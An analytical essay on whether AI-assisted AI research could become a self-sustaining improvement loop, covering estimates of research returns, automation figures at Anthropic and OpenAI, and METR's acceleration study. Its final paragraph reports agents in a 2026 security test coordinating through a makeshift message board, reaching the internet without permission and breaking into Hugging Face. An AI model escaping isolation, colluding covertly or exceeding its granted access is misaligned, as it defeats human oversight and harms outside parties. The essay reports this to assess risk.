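Bloom and his co-authors' finding that doubling a chip's density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s may look like proof that *r* is low. In fact it implies the opposite. An 18-fold increase in research effort is about four doublings, and over the roughly four decades that they studied, density doubled about twenty times. That makes *r* for chips about 5. (Their measure of effort includes spending on equipment, so the figure for people alone would be lower.)

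Chips therefore had a high return to research, *r*, but this was not enough to set off runaway progress. Denser chips gave designers better tools, but people had to supply most of the growth in research effort, so the history of chips is a poor guide to what would happen if AI did the research itself.

Estimates of *r* for AI software fall on both sides of 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of their three 90 percent intervals extend below 1, one of them to 0.38. Compute was growing quickly in the years they studied, so they may have credited researchers with gains that came from more compute, which would make their estimates too high. But most such estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would make them too low.

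Newer figures are closer to 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that models become 2.5 times as efficient to run each year while research staff grow by a factor of 2.4, which gives an *r* of about 1.07. The efficiency figure pools four estimates, and the one that most directly measures the cost of running a model would give an *r* of about 1.36.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so their *r* is 1. They also list estimates of yearly efficiency gains, from 2.5-fold for pretraining at the frontier to tenfold for the whole process. If research effort triples, these estimates would give an *r* of 0.8 and 2.1, respectively. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, reviewed earlier estimates and found a runaway improvement in software plausible but the evidence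 inconclusive, which still seems right.

### How much of the research AI does

Most figures on automated AI research come from the companies that do it. Anthropic published several in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026 and more in September. METR (2026) surveyed a wider group of technical workers.

| Measure | Figure | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote, May 2026 | Over 80% | Anthropic |
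| Code merged per Anthropic engineer, compared with 2024 | About 8× | Anthropic |
| Anthropic employees' estimates of their own output with AI | About 4× | Anthropic, in a survey of 130 people |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude "leads" | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, with its own models as raters |
| Technical workers' estimates of the value of their work with AI | 1.4–2× | METR |

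Claude "leads" a task, in Anthropic's sense, if it can do most of the work from a general instruction while people supervise, so a figure of 26 percent doesn't mean that people have left a quarter of the research to Claude. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports that Anthropic thinks its productivity figures probably overstate the gain. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. People also tend to overrate speed. The technical workers in METR's survey said AI made them about three times as fast, but estimated that it at most doubled the value of their work.

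OpenAI makes a similar claim about its "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from February 2026, describes the company's plan to run hundreds of thousands of these interns. In September, OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached the research intern milestone. But Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

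Two experiments suggest that AI agents have more difficulty with open-ended research than with engineering. Anthropic gave its agents an unsolved problem in AI safety, which was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had made modest progress in about a week, and the agents nearly solved the problem in 800 hours of combined work, according to Business Standard, though people had chosen the problem. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

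Narayanan and Kapoor present this work in their newsletter under the title "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may be hard to please when judging work on a question from their own paper. Still, the results fit the broader pattern that AI does best when someone has already defined success.

### METR's study of Anthropic

In an 11-week study inside Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, METR estimated that the company had recently made two years' progress in one. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR put the true figure between 1.3 and 3.

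This goes further than Anthropic did in September, when it found no sustained twofold acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that that month's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The documentation for a later model, Haiku 5.5, put the speed-up at 1.7 times. METR's number is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released.

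METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. New kinds of training could also explain it, and Epoch AI attributed an earlier acceleration to reasoning models. But METR's comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, already includes the first year of reasoning models. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, mainly through the help it gives people. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* adds that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

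The index calls for caution because it covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI research may advance fastest, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, including its tentative view that no major bottleneck will stop progress in the next twelve months. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report this kind of information.

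Meanwhile, Epoch AI's index of the best public models kept rising by 14 points a year. Both findings can be true, because one company can speed up as it catches up with and passes its rivals, and the index doesn't include its unreleased models. Determining whether the whole field has accelerated would require similar data from other companies.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI that helps to build its successors leads to self-sustaining acceleration only if each improvement makes the next one sufficiently easier. If AI doubled the research effort once and later models added nothing more, progress would speed up at first, then gradually slow again as the easier improvements ran out.

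Cunningham and colleagues express this as a product of three numbers:

(return to research) × (research effort gained from better AI) × (better AI gained from efficiency) > 1

They assume that the return to research, *r*, is 1, and estimate the last number at 6.5 from the relation between compute and scores on Epoch AI's index. The middle number must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15 percent.

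The available evidence suggests a smaller gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. Even if Anthropic's staff were right that AI had since quadrupled their output, the gain would be 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). A gain of 15 percent per point would have raised productivity about ninefold. Employees did report a twelvefold gain in October, but they had newer and stronger models, and the figure comes from informal polls that METR considers very weak evidence.

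This calculation is rough, and the threshold depends heavily on *r*. If *r* were 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, a gain of 8 percent per point would be enough, and a fourfold gain, if real, would already exceed that. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. However, the gain per point has been rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate what the newest models add.

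Ramez Naam reached a similar conclusion the same month because he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Both analyses came before METR's study, which shows faster progress with AI's help but does not show that the loop has become self-sustaining. Chan and colleagues also think productivity gains remain below the threshold, though they expect newer systems to be approaching it.

The AI Futures Project predicted in 2025 that a self-improvement loop would begin within two to ten years. One of its members, in an undated comment on Hyperdimensional, estimated that the AI of the time sped up research overall by less than 50 percent, because it could do only some parts of the work. METR's estimate for Anthropic is much higher. Mowshowitz says progress is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

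Other forecasts point to 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March of that year, and Clark gives a 60 percent chance that AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of the year. Chan and colleagues extend METR's time-horizon trend and find that AI might complete months-long research projects by mid-2028, though the strongest models already exceed the range METR can measure reliably. Forecasters surveyed in August 2025 were more doubtful. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent.

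### What a breakthrough in the laboratory would change

Narayanan accepts that a discontinuity such as self-improvement could be an exception to his framework. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he takes the possibility seriously but is "not particularly losing sleep over it", because he doesn't expect any laboratory milestone to end most jobs suddenly.

His main reason is the framework's central premise that AI affects people mainly through deployment. In passages that the AI Futures Project quotes, he and Kapoor also doubt that more research always means more progress. The number of AI papers has repeatedly doubled in less than two years, but researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, and for decades they neglected neural networks. A study of more than a billion citations found that new ideas break through less easily in fields that publish more. A million AI researchers trained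 on the same literature might share the same blind spots. The AI Futures Project agrees that this could happen but points out that AI research is still advancing very quickly.

*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* offers another reason for doubt. It argues that a system can learn to solve problems only if it has a source of them, and that slow, expensive work in the real world is the only source. An AI system that improved itself inside a data centre would become very good at the problems available there. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Progress could accelerate in programming and mathematics while most of the economy changed little. But they add that a narrow system might discover a much more efficient way of learning, and the gains could then spread quickly.

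There may be no recognisable milestone. The February essay in Hyperdimensional predicts that AI research will be automated gradually and almost entirely out of public view. This supports Narayanan's doubts about sudden unemployment, but it also makes his exception hard to apply, since outsiders might not learn of the discontinuity until well after it had begun.

His argument is more convincing about jobs than about danger. A new model cannot replace an accountant until a firm decides to use it, but it can do harm before anyone outside the laboratory uses it. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in a security test that was supposed to keep them isolated from one another. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
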